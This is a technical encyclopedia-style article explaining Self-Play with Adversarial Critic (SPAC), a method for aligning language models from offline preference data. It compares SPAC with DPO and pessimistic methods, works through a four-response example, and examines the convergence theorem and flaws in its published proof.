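# Self-Play with Adversarial Critic (SPAC), a method for aligning language models from offline preference data

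## Why learning from a fixed set of preferences can fail

Self-Play with Adversarial Critic (SPAC) is a method for training a language model on a fixed collection of preference judgments. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* as an algorithm that has a convergence proof and still runs on a large model. An unrelated 2022 attack on graph neural networks by Lin and colleagues has the same acronym.

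Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers. Preference training comes next, using comparisons in which a person or another AI model has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Theorists describe the model as a *policy*, written π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

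*Offline preference data* are a set of n comparisons, fixed before training starts. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Online methods instead collect new judgments on the current model's responses, which helps with the problem described below but requires paying for annotation at every round. Theory for the offline case usually assumes that π_ref generated both responses in each pair. In practice, developers often reuse public data sets containing other models' responses, so the assumption holds only roughly.

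### From comparisons to a training loss

A comparison says which response is better and nothing about how good either one is. To get from one to the other, most methods assume the *Bradley–Terry model*: every response has a hidden reward r*(x, y), and the chance that an annotator prefers one response depends on the difference in rewards,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

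When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 about 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so only differences in reward can be learned from comparisons.

*Maximum-likelihood fitting* then picks the reward function r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. In other words, it minimizes the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)) over the data. The classical recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), next searches for a policy that scores well on r̂ without moving too far from the starting model:

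$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from π_ref.

This recipe needs a separate reward network and a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution for any reward r:

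$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizing term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to add up. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. In the difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) the term β log Z(x) therefore appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Putting what remains into the maximum-likelihood loss gives the DPO loss, which involves only the policy:

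$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the *implicit reward*. DPO still fits a reward by maximum likelihood, under a change of variables, so it has the same problems as any method that relies on the best-fitting reward.

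### What goes wrong where data are sparse

A fitted reward r̂ is accurate for the kinds of responses that appear in the data, but its scores for other kinds are extrapolated. Optimizing a policy for the highest score therefore tends to favor responses whose scores are mistakenly high. The result is *overoptimization*, in which the score on r̂ keeps rising while the responses get worse.

More data does not necessarily fix this. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four possible responses in which the policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, at every sample size above one. With a more cautious method, discussed below, the gap on the same problem shrinks toward zero at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

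Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a similar case that includes the KL penalty and is small enough to work through by hand. It has one prompt and four responses, here called A to D. B and C are rare, and π_ref writes each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The analyst knows that A is worth 0.5, that D is worth 0, and that one of B and C is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which.

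If n = 10, the probability that neither B nor C appears in any of the ten comparisons is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Both candidate reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the fitting step may return the wrong one. The table shows DPO's closed-form solution in that case, with β = 0.1.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
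| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% |
| B | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.004% |
| C | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |

Training lowers the expected true reward from 0.30 to about 0.03. Nothing in the data favors C. The two responses in the data, A and D, both lose probability.

Raising β helps only up to a point. In this example, the best β is a little above 0.5 and gives an expected reward of about 0.34, while a policy that always answered A would earn 0.5. A larger β pulls the policy back toward π_ref. Huang and colleagues prove that for every β up to 1/(2 log n), DPO's expected reward falls short of A's by at least a fixed amount, however large n becomes. A more elaborate construction extends the failure to all β. These are worst cases, in which rare responses become rarer as the data set grows and a tie breaks the wrong way. They rule out a general guarantee for DPO but do not predict how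 often real training runs will fail.

The KL penalty is weak because it grows only logarithmically as a response gets rarer under π_ref. Moving all probability onto a response that π_ref generates with probability p incurs a penalty of β log(1/p), which is about 3β when p is 1/20 and only 14.5β when p is one in two million. The evidence about a response shrinks in proportion to p, so the penalty grows much more slowly than the uncertainty. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal KL-regularized policy can multiply a response's probability by a factor on the order of e^(R/β). Even when the fitted reward is right, the penalty keeps the policy near π_ref and away from the true optimum.

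Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this failure in a real language model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, they trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarize Reddit posts. They used a separate "golden" reward model in place of human judgment, both to label the training pairs and to score the results, so that they could measure true quality directly. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate against the chosen summaries peaked after the model had seen 30–40% of the data, then declined as the KL divergence from π_ref kept growing. The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its usual size, because this β is a weak penalty (they treat 0.05 as standard for dialogue tasks) and the golden reward model only stands in for human judgment.

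Their explanation fits the toy example. DPO's loss includes only responses from the data set, not those the model writes as it trains. Early in training, the model's responses resemble those in the data set, and the loss acts approximately like a KL penalty. Once they diverge, the loss restrains the model only on the recorded responses, and probability can shift to responses that no annotator compared. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found DPO-style training lowers the probability of responses in the data and favors ones outside it.

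### How much the data must cover

Theorists describe this as a problem of coverage, or *concentrability*, which compares how often a given policy produces each response with how often π_ref did. If the policy mostly produces responses that π_ref produced often, the data cover it well and its value is easy to estimate. In the example above, the data cover "always answer A" very well but hardly cover "always answer B", so no method could learn from them that B is the best response.

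*All-policy concentrability* is the condition that the data cover every policy in the class the method searches, including the bad ones. An algorithm that maximizes the best-fitting reward needs this condition because a single poorly covered policy with an inflated score can lead it to choose the wrong policy. The bound that Viano and colleagues state for DPO therefore grows with the coverage coefficient of the worst-covered policy in the class. A language model can produce an astronomical number of texts, so nobody can expect a data set to satisfy the condition.

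*Single-policy concentrability* requires only that the data cover the policy the learner wants to match, usually the optimal one. A method that succeeds under this condition will do about as well as the best policy that the data cover adequately, and never much worse than π_ref. If π_ref would almost never write the ideal answers, the condition fails and the guarantee is of little use.

### Pessimism, and why it was hard to use

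The standard method for learning with only single-policy coverage is *pessimism*, which judges a policy by a low estimate of its reward that is still consistent with the data. The simplest, pointwise form subtracts a margin of error from the estimated reward of every response, with a wider margin where there are fewer observations. In the example, A keeps a value of 0.5 because it has that value under both candidate rewards. B and C each fall to 0 because each has a value of 0 under at least one candidate reward. Pessimism therefore selects A, which is the best choice the data can support.

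Zhu and colleagues worked this out for linear rewards, where r(x, y) is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. The weights that are plausible given the data then form an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights θ̂, and the worst case inside it has a formula:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \bar\phi_\pi^{\top}\hat\theta \;-\; c\,\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi}.$$

Here φ̄_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, relative to a fixed reference vector, and Σ measures how much the compared responses in the data differed in each direction of feature space. The subtracted term is large when the policy relies on directions in which the data hardly varied. The factor c shrinks as n grows. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong et al., 2023) applies pessimism to the KL-regularized objective used in practice, but according to Ji and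 colleagues, its guarantees also depend heavily on linearity. If training changes the whole network, a language model's reward is not linear in any fixed set of features, and Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the linearity assumption. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the best-fitting reward and then collects the set 𝓡 of all reward functions whose log-likelihood on the data is nearly as high. It returns the policy with the best worst case over that set:

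$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big).$$

The subtraction is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a policy's value is meaningful only relative to a baseline. FREEHAND's error shrinks like 1/√n under single-policy coverage, for general classes of reward function. But the inner minimum can be hard to compute. For a linear reward, 𝓡 is an ellipsoid and the minimum has a simple formula. For a neural network, 𝓡 is the set of all weight settings that fit the data almost as well as the best one. No one has a usable description of that set, and the algorithm has to find its worst member again for each policy it considers. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general.

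Ji and colleagues group all three methods under pointwise pessimism and attribute the difficulty to the pointwise bound. The label is somewhat loose, because FREEHAND searches for the worst reward function for each policy, not for each response, and the formula from Zhu and colleagues bounds a policy's expected reward. The harder obstacle seems to be the confidence set. In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues sketched a way around it that drops the hard constraint, penalizes reward functions that fit the data badly, and trains a policy network and a reward network against each other by gradient steps. This is close to the game at the center of SPAC. But their theorem covers the constrained version, and the relaxed one still needs a second network and a reinforcement learning loop, both of which DPO had made it attractive to avoid.

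One existing method ran easily on large models but had no guarantee under realistic data coverage. Other methods had the guarantee, but nobody could run them at that scale in the form their proofs required. Ji and colleagues wanted a method with the guarantee that was also practical for large models. They used on-average pessimism, which requires only that the estimate of a policy's expected reward be low, and a loss that, like DPO's, involves only the policy.

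## The game between policy and critic, and the loss it becomes

Ji and colleagues treat preference training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy π. The follower is a reward function f, the *critic*, which comes from a class 𝓕 of candidate reward functions. The game uses two quantities. One is the policy's estimated advantage over the reference policy when f scores the responses:

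$$\mathrm{Adv}(f,\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[f(x_j,y_j)-f(x_j,y'_j)\big],\qquad y_j\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_j),\quad y'_j\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_j).$$

Here y_j is a new response sampled from π. The comparison response y'_j comes from π_ref and can be one that is already in the data. The other quantity measures how badly f fits the recorded preferences. It is the same negative log-likelihood that ordinary reward fitting minimizes:

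$$\mathrm{Misfit}(f)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(f(x_i,y_i^+)-f(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

The game is then

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathrm{Adv}(f^{\pi},\pi),\qquad\text{where }f^{\pi}\text{ minimizes }\;\mathrm{Adv}(f,\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Misfit}(f)\;\text{ over }f\in\mathcal F.$$

For each policy, the critic is the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to π_ref, subject to a penalty for disagreeing with the annotators. The solution is the policy that scores best against its own critic. The smaller the penalty weight λ, the further the critic can move from the best-fitting reward to score the policy low. The penalty replaces the hard constraint that made FREEHAND so difficult to run, so SPAC doesn't need an explicit description of a confidence set.

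### Pessimism about an average

The critic provides *on-average pessimism*. It should underestimate the policy's expected advantage,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[f]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*],$$

but it may overrate some responses as long as it underrates others by enough. Ji and colleagues write the condition without the two reference terms, but preference data can support only the relative form.

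The idea comes from reinforcement learning for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) scored a policy by the lowest value it received at the starting state from any value function roughly consistent with the recorded data. Earlier methods subtracted a penalty at every state and action, which can make an algorithm too pessimistic to find good policies.

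Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a Stackelberg game. SPAC's game is nearly the same, but it uses the likelihood of the preferences in place of their penalty for inconsistency with observed rewards and transitions. They also replaced the policy's value with its advantage over the policy that collected the data. This guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the data-collecting policy for any weight on the penalty, if the candidate value functions include the true one and there are enough data. The true value function has a penalty of zero, so the critic's estimate of a policy's advantage can't exceed the true advantage. The data-collecting policy has an advantage of zero over itself under any critic. The winning policy's estimated advantage must therefore be at least zero, and its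 true advantage must be at least as large as that estimate.

In one set of tests on a simulated hopping robot, Cheng and colleagues' method beat the data-collecting policy at penalty weights from 0.01 to 10. A version that estimated the policy's value directly did so only over a narrow range of weights. Cheng and colleagues used the subtraction to make their method robust, but with preference data it is necessary. Preferences are also noisy, so the reward that fits them best may not be the true one, and SPAC's critic is pessimistic only up to an error that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

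### SPAC-T, step by step

Solving the game directly is hard, because evaluating a single policy means finding a new critic for it. SPAC-T, the theoretical form of the algorithm, alternates between the two players instead. It starts from an initial policy π₁, normally the model before preference training, and repeats two steps:

1. **Critic step.** Find the critic for the current policy, which is the $f_t$ in 𝓕 that minimizes $\mathrm{Adv}(f_t,\pi_t)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Misfit}(f_t)$.
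2. **Policy step.** Reweight every response by its score, $\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f_t(x,y)/\eta}$.

SPAC outputs a uniform mixture of the policies π₁ to π_T. To use it, one picks a round at random and samples from that round's policy.

The policy step is a form of *mirror descent*. The new policy exactly maximizes E_π[f_t] − η·KL(π‖π_t). This is the KL-regularized objective behind DPO, except that it penalizes divergence from the previous policy π_t instead of π_ref. Many small steps can therefore move the policy far from π_ref if successive critics keep scoring the same responses highly.

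The constant η controls the size of each step. If one response scores 1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e^(1/η) per round, which is about 1.1 for η = 10 and about 22,000 for η = 0.1. Small steps matter because the critic changes in response to the policy. Mirror descent with a suitable η has *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds the policies score, on average, almost as well against the sequence of critics as the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

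### The four-response example again

The example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose n = 10 again and neither B nor C appears in the data. The two candidate reward functions are r₁, which gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and r₂, which swaps those rewards. Both give A a reward of 0.5 and D a reward of 0.

In SPAC-T the fit penalty is then the same for both functions, so λ has no effect on the choice between them. The critic is whichever function gives the policy the lower score, which is the one that assigns the reward of 1 to the response the policy writes less often. The policy's estimated advantage is therefore

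$$\tfrac12\,\pi(A)+\min\{\pi(B),\pi(C)\}-0.30.$$

At the start, B and C are equally likely, so the critic could be either function. Suppose it is r₂. The policy step then raises C relative to B, which makes r₁ the critic in the next round and brings B back level with C. Over the two rounds, A, B and C each get a total score of 1, while D gets 0. The first three therefore keep their original ratio of 10 : 1 : 1, and D's probability shrinks toward zero. The table shows the limit for small steps, assuming that averages over the policy's responses are exact rather than estimated from a few samples.

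| Response | π_ref | DPO, β = 0.1, wrong reward | SPAC-T, small steps | Pointwise pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 6.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| B | 5% | 0.004% | 8.3% | 0% |
| C | 5% | 93.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| D | 40% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected true reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SPAC-T's policy earns 0.5 whichever function is true, because a gain on either B or C offsets a loss on the other. With η = 10, D's probability falls below 0.5% after 100 rounds. The mixture of policies from all rounds earns slightly less, about 0.45, because it includes the early ones.

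Large steps make the result worse. With η = 0.1 and r₂ as the first critic, one round of SPAC-T produces exactly the policy in the DPO column. The next round corrects this, but if every tie breaks the same way, half of the policies in the mixture put almost all their probability on C. The mixture's expected reward is then about 0.27, lower than that of π_ref.

Pointwise pessimism, which selects A alone, would value SPAC-T's policy at only 0.42, although the policy is worth 0.5 under both r₁ and r₂. It undervalues the policy because it treats B and C as worthless at the same time, which is not true under either function. This doesn't reduce the reward it earns here, but it would if A were worth 0.4. The pointwise method would still choose A and earn 0.4, while SPAC-T would move toward an even split between B and C, which is certain to earn 0.5. FREEHAND would also find that split, so SPAC-T's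 advantage over it is computational.

The example favors on-average pessimism because it has only two candidate reward functions. A neural network could probably also represent a third, in which B and C are both worthless. If that function were a candidate, raising B and C above their original 5% would lower the policy's guaranteed advantage, and SPAC-T would behave more like the pointwise method.

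### One loss for both players

SPAC-T is still awkward to use with a language model. It keeps a reward network in memory beside the policy, and its policy step requires a normalizing sum over every possible text. Training two networks against each other can also be unstable. For instance, Cheng and colleagues gave their critic a learning rate 1,000 times that of the policy.

Ji and colleagues remove all three problems with the change of variables that DPO uses. Rearranging the policy step gives the critic in terms of two successive policies:

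$$f_t(x,y)=\eta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}+\eta\log Z_t(x).$$

The term with Z_t cancels, as it does in DPO, because both parts of the critic's objective compare responses to the same prompt. Write h(x, y) for what remains, η log(π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)), where π is a candidate for the next policy. Choosing a critic is then the same as choosing the next policy, and the two steps merge into one:

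$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\underbrace{h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y'_i)}_{\text{advantage term}}\;\underbrace{-\,\lambda\log\sigma\big(h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)\big)}_{\text{preference term}}\Big\}.$$

In the SPAC loss, the preference term is λ times the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy. The same network serves as the critic of the old policy and as the new policy, which is why the method is called "self-play". In each round, the developer samples one response per prompt from π_t, trains on the loss, and uses the result as the next π_t. Sampling takes computing time, but nobody has to label the new responses because the loss uses only their probabilities.

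For y', Ji and colleagues allow the chosen response, the rejected response, or an average of the two log-ratios, and they used the average in their experiment. The average is closest to the theory because, if π_ref wrote both responses in a pair, together they are a representative sample of its output, while the chosen one alone is better than a typical response.

The choice affects which probabilities rise and fall. The table gives the direct push on each response's log-probability at the start of a round, when π still equals π_t. Values are in multiples of η, and a positive value means that training raises the probability.

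| Response | y' is the chosen response | y' averages both | y' is the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1 + λ/2 | (1 + λ)/2 | λ/2 |
| Rejected | −λ/2 | (1 − λ)/2 | 1 − λ/2 |
| Self-generated | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The preference term always raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and its push weakens as the gap between them widens. The advantage term's push is constant. With the averaged y', the advantage term also raises the rejected response, so the net push on that response is downward only if λ exceeds 1. The choice of y' matters much less when λ is large.

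The loss lowers the model's own responses, many of which are good, but the advantage term also raises y' by the same amount. Over many prompts, the net effect is to lower the kinds of response that π_t generates more often than the source of y' does, and to raise the kinds it generates less often. If the model drifts toward text that no annotator compared, that text appears among its samples and the loss lowers it, a correction that DPO lacks.

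The rewritten loss does not limit the ratio π/π_t, so training can make the advantage term arbitrarily negative by driving the probability of a sampled response toward zero. SPAC-T rules this out by assuming that every function in 𝓕 is bounded. In their experiment, Ji and colleagues instead put the advantage term inside a log-sigmoid. The set of available critics also changes from round to round, whereas SPAC-T draws every critic from the same 𝓕. In each round, the set consists of the functions that can be written as a log-ratio between some available policy and π_t.

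### DPO and imitation as limiting cases

As λ goes to infinity, the advantage term becomes negligible. A single round starting from π_ref is then DPO, with η in the role of β.

If λ goes to zero, the preferences drop out and SPAC becomes a version of Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed for data that contain example answers but no comparisons. In each round of SPIN, described in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, the model writes its own answer to every prompt and is trained to prefer the example to that answer. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a six-task benchmark from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from the data set on which the model had already been fine-tuned. SPAC's advantage term amounts to a linear loss when y' is the chosen response, whereas SPIN as published uses a logistic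 loss. Chen and colleagues considered a linear loss but rejected it because it has no lower bound.

In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SPIN as *adversarial imitation learning*, in which a reward function learns to distinguish the examples from the model's output while the policy learns to remove the difference. With a linear loss and bounded rewards, this minimizes the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the model and the source of the examples. With the logistic loss, each round multiplies the KL divergence from the source to the model by at most 1 − 1/β, so β = 2 at least halves it. The proof assumes perfect optimization in each round and β of at least 1. In practice β is usually far smaller, and Li and colleagues used 0.001 for a related method.

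They also found that the logistic loss does not make SPIN stable. It leaves the implicit reward unbounded, and in their training runs the size of the gradient started near 10,000, then collapsed to about 0.0001.

A model that only imitates can at best become as good as its examples. When Li and colleagues ran their own variant for six rounds on Qwen3-4B, its scores leveled off after the third. For SPAC with λ = 0, the limit depends on y'. If y' is the chosen response, the model can at best learn to write like the chosen responses. If y' averages the chosen and rejected responses and π_ref wrote both, the model is imitating π_ref, so a model that starts as π_ref has nothing to learn. Any improvement beyond the source of y' has to come from the preference term.

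## What the convergence theorem proves and what it assumes

Ji and colleagues prove a limit on how far SPAC's output can fall short of the best policy. The shortfall, or *suboptimality*, is the expected true reward of an optimal policy π* minus that of SPAC's output π̂. By their Theorem 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\;\le\; O\left(\mathfrak C\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;R\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;R\sqrt{\frac{c_{\mathrm{KL}}}{T}}\right).$$

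The O(·) hides constant factors. The terms with n are errors from limited data, and the term with T is the error from stopping after T rounds. The other symbols are:

- R bounds the rewards. Every function in the critic's class 𝓕 takes values between −R and R.
- |Π| is the number of policies in the class the method searches. In practical SPAC a critic is a log-ratio between two policies, so log |𝓕| is at most 2 log |Π|, and the proof treats the two as interchangeable.
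- c_KL is the KL divergence of π* from the initial policy, averaged over prompts.
- κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the range of reward differences. It converts errors in preference probabilities into errors in rewards.
- 𝕮, written $\mathfrak C$ in the formula, is the coverage coefficient.

To define the coverage coefficient, let e_f be the error that a function f makes about the difference in reward between two responses y and y′. Then

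$$\mathfrak C^2=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^\star,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e_f]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e_f^2]}.$$

The denominator is f's squared error on pairs like those in the data. The numerator is f's squared error on the advantage of π* over π_ref. The coefficient is large if some reward function fits the data well but badly misestimates π*'s advantage. It is never larger than the square root of the highest ratio π*/π_ref, and it can be much smaller. In the four-response example, it is 0 for "always answer A" because both candidate functions give that policy the same advantage over π_ref. For "always answer B" it is √(n/2), which cancels the √n in the bound, so more data never produces a guarantee.

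The bound holds for any comparison policy π*, optimal or not, with that policy's own coverage and c_KL, provided that λ and η are set for it. The guarantee therefore needs only single-policy concentrability.

The theorem assumes that the comparisons are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the responses are sampled from π_ref, and that the true reward r* belongs to 𝓕. It also requires η to be proportional to R√(T/c_KL) and λ to grow as 𝕮√n, but a developer knows neither c_KL nor 𝕮. The guarantee applies to the mixture of all T policies, not to the last policy alone.

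### How the proof works

The mixture's suboptimality is the average of the suboptimalities of its T policies, so the proof considers one round at a time. Write A_f(π) for the expected advantage of π over π_ref when f scores the responses. For the policy π_t and its critic f_t,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi_t)=\underbrace{A_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-A_{f_t}(\pi^\star)}_{\text{critic underrates }\pi^\star}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[f_t]-\mathbb E_{\pi_t}[f_t]}_{\text{regret}}+\underbrace{A_{f_t}(\pi_t)}_{\text{estimated advantage}}-\underbrace{A_{r^\star}(\pi_t)}_{\text{true advantage}}.$$

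The last two terms together are the amount by which the critic overrates the current policy. Pessimism keeps this small. The critic minimizes Adv + λ·Misfit over 𝓕, and the true reward was one of its options, so f_t must score at least as low as r* on that objective:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f_t,\pi_t)-\mathrm{Adv}(r^\star,\pi_t)\;\le\;-\lambda\,G,\qquad G=\mathrm{Misfit}(f_t)-\mathrm{Misfit}(r^\star).$$

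The critic can overrate the policy only if it fits the recorded preferences better than the true reward r* does. A function in 𝓕 may do so by chance, but with high probability none has a misfit more than log(|𝓕|/δ)/n below that of r*.

Pessimism has a cost, because a critic that departs from the data to score π_t low may also underrate π*. The likelihood limits this damage. A function that fits the preferences almost as well as r* must predict almost the same preference probabilities on typical pairs. Dividing by the slope of the sigmoid turns that into a statement about rewards:

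$$\mathbb E_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e_{f_t}^2]\;\lesssim\;\kappa^2\left(G+\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

By the definition of 𝕮, the critic underrates π* by at most 𝕮 times the square root of the left side. Since a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, this amount is, up to constants, at most

$$\frac{\mathfrak C^2\kappa^2}{4\lambda}+\lambda\,G+\lambda\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

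The λG here cancels the −λG from the pessimism step, so when the critic moves away from the data, its extra pessimism about π_t offsets its error about π*. Of the two remaining terms, one grows with λ and the other shrinks. The best tradeoff between them, λ = ½𝕮κ√(n/log(|𝓕|/δ)), gives the first term of the theorem. The second term comes from replacing expectations with averages over n prompts.

That leaves the regret, which mirror descent controls. Consider the KL divergence of π* from the current policy. It starts at c_KL and can never fall below zero. Whenever π* outscores π_t under the current critic, the update reduces the divergence by about the gap in score divided by η, less a correction of order R²/η². The total of the gaps is therefore limited. Ji and colleagues' version of the bound is

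$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[f_t]-\mathbb E_{\pi_t}[f_t]\big)\;\le\;\frac{2R^2T}{\eta}+\eta\,c_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With the best η, the average regret is of order R√(c_KL/T). This holds for any sequence of bounded critic functions, including ones chosen to hurt the policy.

### What the bound amounts to in numbers

If the hidden constants are 1, R = 1 and c_KL = 10, the theorem guarantees an optimization error of at most 0.1 after about 1,000 rounds. A policy that always gives one particular answer has c_KL = 10 if the initial model gives that answer about once in 22,000 attempts. After three rounds, the number in the published experiment, the bound is about 1.8, while the worst possible loss is 2. With the constants in the printed regret bound, the 1,000 rounds become 8,000, and the bound after three rounds is about 5.2, which is uninformative because it exceeds the worst possible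 loss.

The data terms are not reassuring either. If |Π| counts every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters, its logarithm is about 78 billion, and √(log |Π|/n) falls to 0.1 only when n is nearly 8 trillion comparisons. This count greatly overstates how flexible a network is in practice, and χPO's bound (discussed below) contains the same logarithm. The theorem shows how error scales with coverage, data and rounds, but it cannot guarantee the quality of a particular trained model.

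κ adds a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. Ji and colleagues take the smallest slope over differences between −R and R. But if rewards lie between −R and R, two of them can differ by as much as 2R, so the proof needs the wider interval. The exact formula is κ = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), where z is the largest possible difference.

| R | κ as printed (z = R) | κ as the proof needs it (z = 2R) |
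|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 405 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,028 |

The number of comparisons needed grows as κ², so at R = 5 the correction multiplies it by more than 20,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer a response that is better by 5 about 99.3% of the time and one that is better by 6 about 99.8% of the time, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. Viano and colleagues note that every known method that uses only rankings depends exponentially on the reward range, and they cite a conjecture that offline methods cannot avoid this. Their own method also uses ratings of how much better the chosen response is. If those ratings are accurate, the dependence becomes polynomial.

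### Gaps in the printed proof

The derivation above differs from the published one in a few places because some of the published steps do not hold as written. Ji and colleagues did not make these repairs.

Lemma 1 in the paper gives a bound of order κ² log(|𝓕|/δ)/n on the squared error of every function in 𝓕, with high probability. This cannot be right. If 𝓕 includes a function that gives every response a reward of zero, that function's error stays the same however large n becomes. Proving Lemma 1 would require showing that no function fits the data much worse than the true reward r*, but the supporting Lemma 2 shows that no function fits much better. The mistake does not affect the main argument, which needs only Lemma 3, the inequality with G above. Lemma 3 bounds each function's error by how much worse it fits than r*.

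The repair increases λ by a factor of κ², because the printed proof applies κ² only to the log(|𝓕|/δ)/n part of the inequality and leaves out G. The corrected λ doesn't change the theorem's rate, but keeping the printed λ would make the first term κ² times larger.

Another step treats the chosen responses as a sample from π_ref, although their average reward is higher. For example, if π_ref produces two responses equally often, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, its average reward is 0.5, but the chosen responses average about 0.62. More data does not remove this bias. Averaging over both responses in each pair, as in the experiment, does. The proof also works with only the chosen responses if they serve as the baseline throughout. No response is more than twice as common among the chosen ones as under π_ref, so this change replaces 𝕮 with at most 𝕮 + √2.

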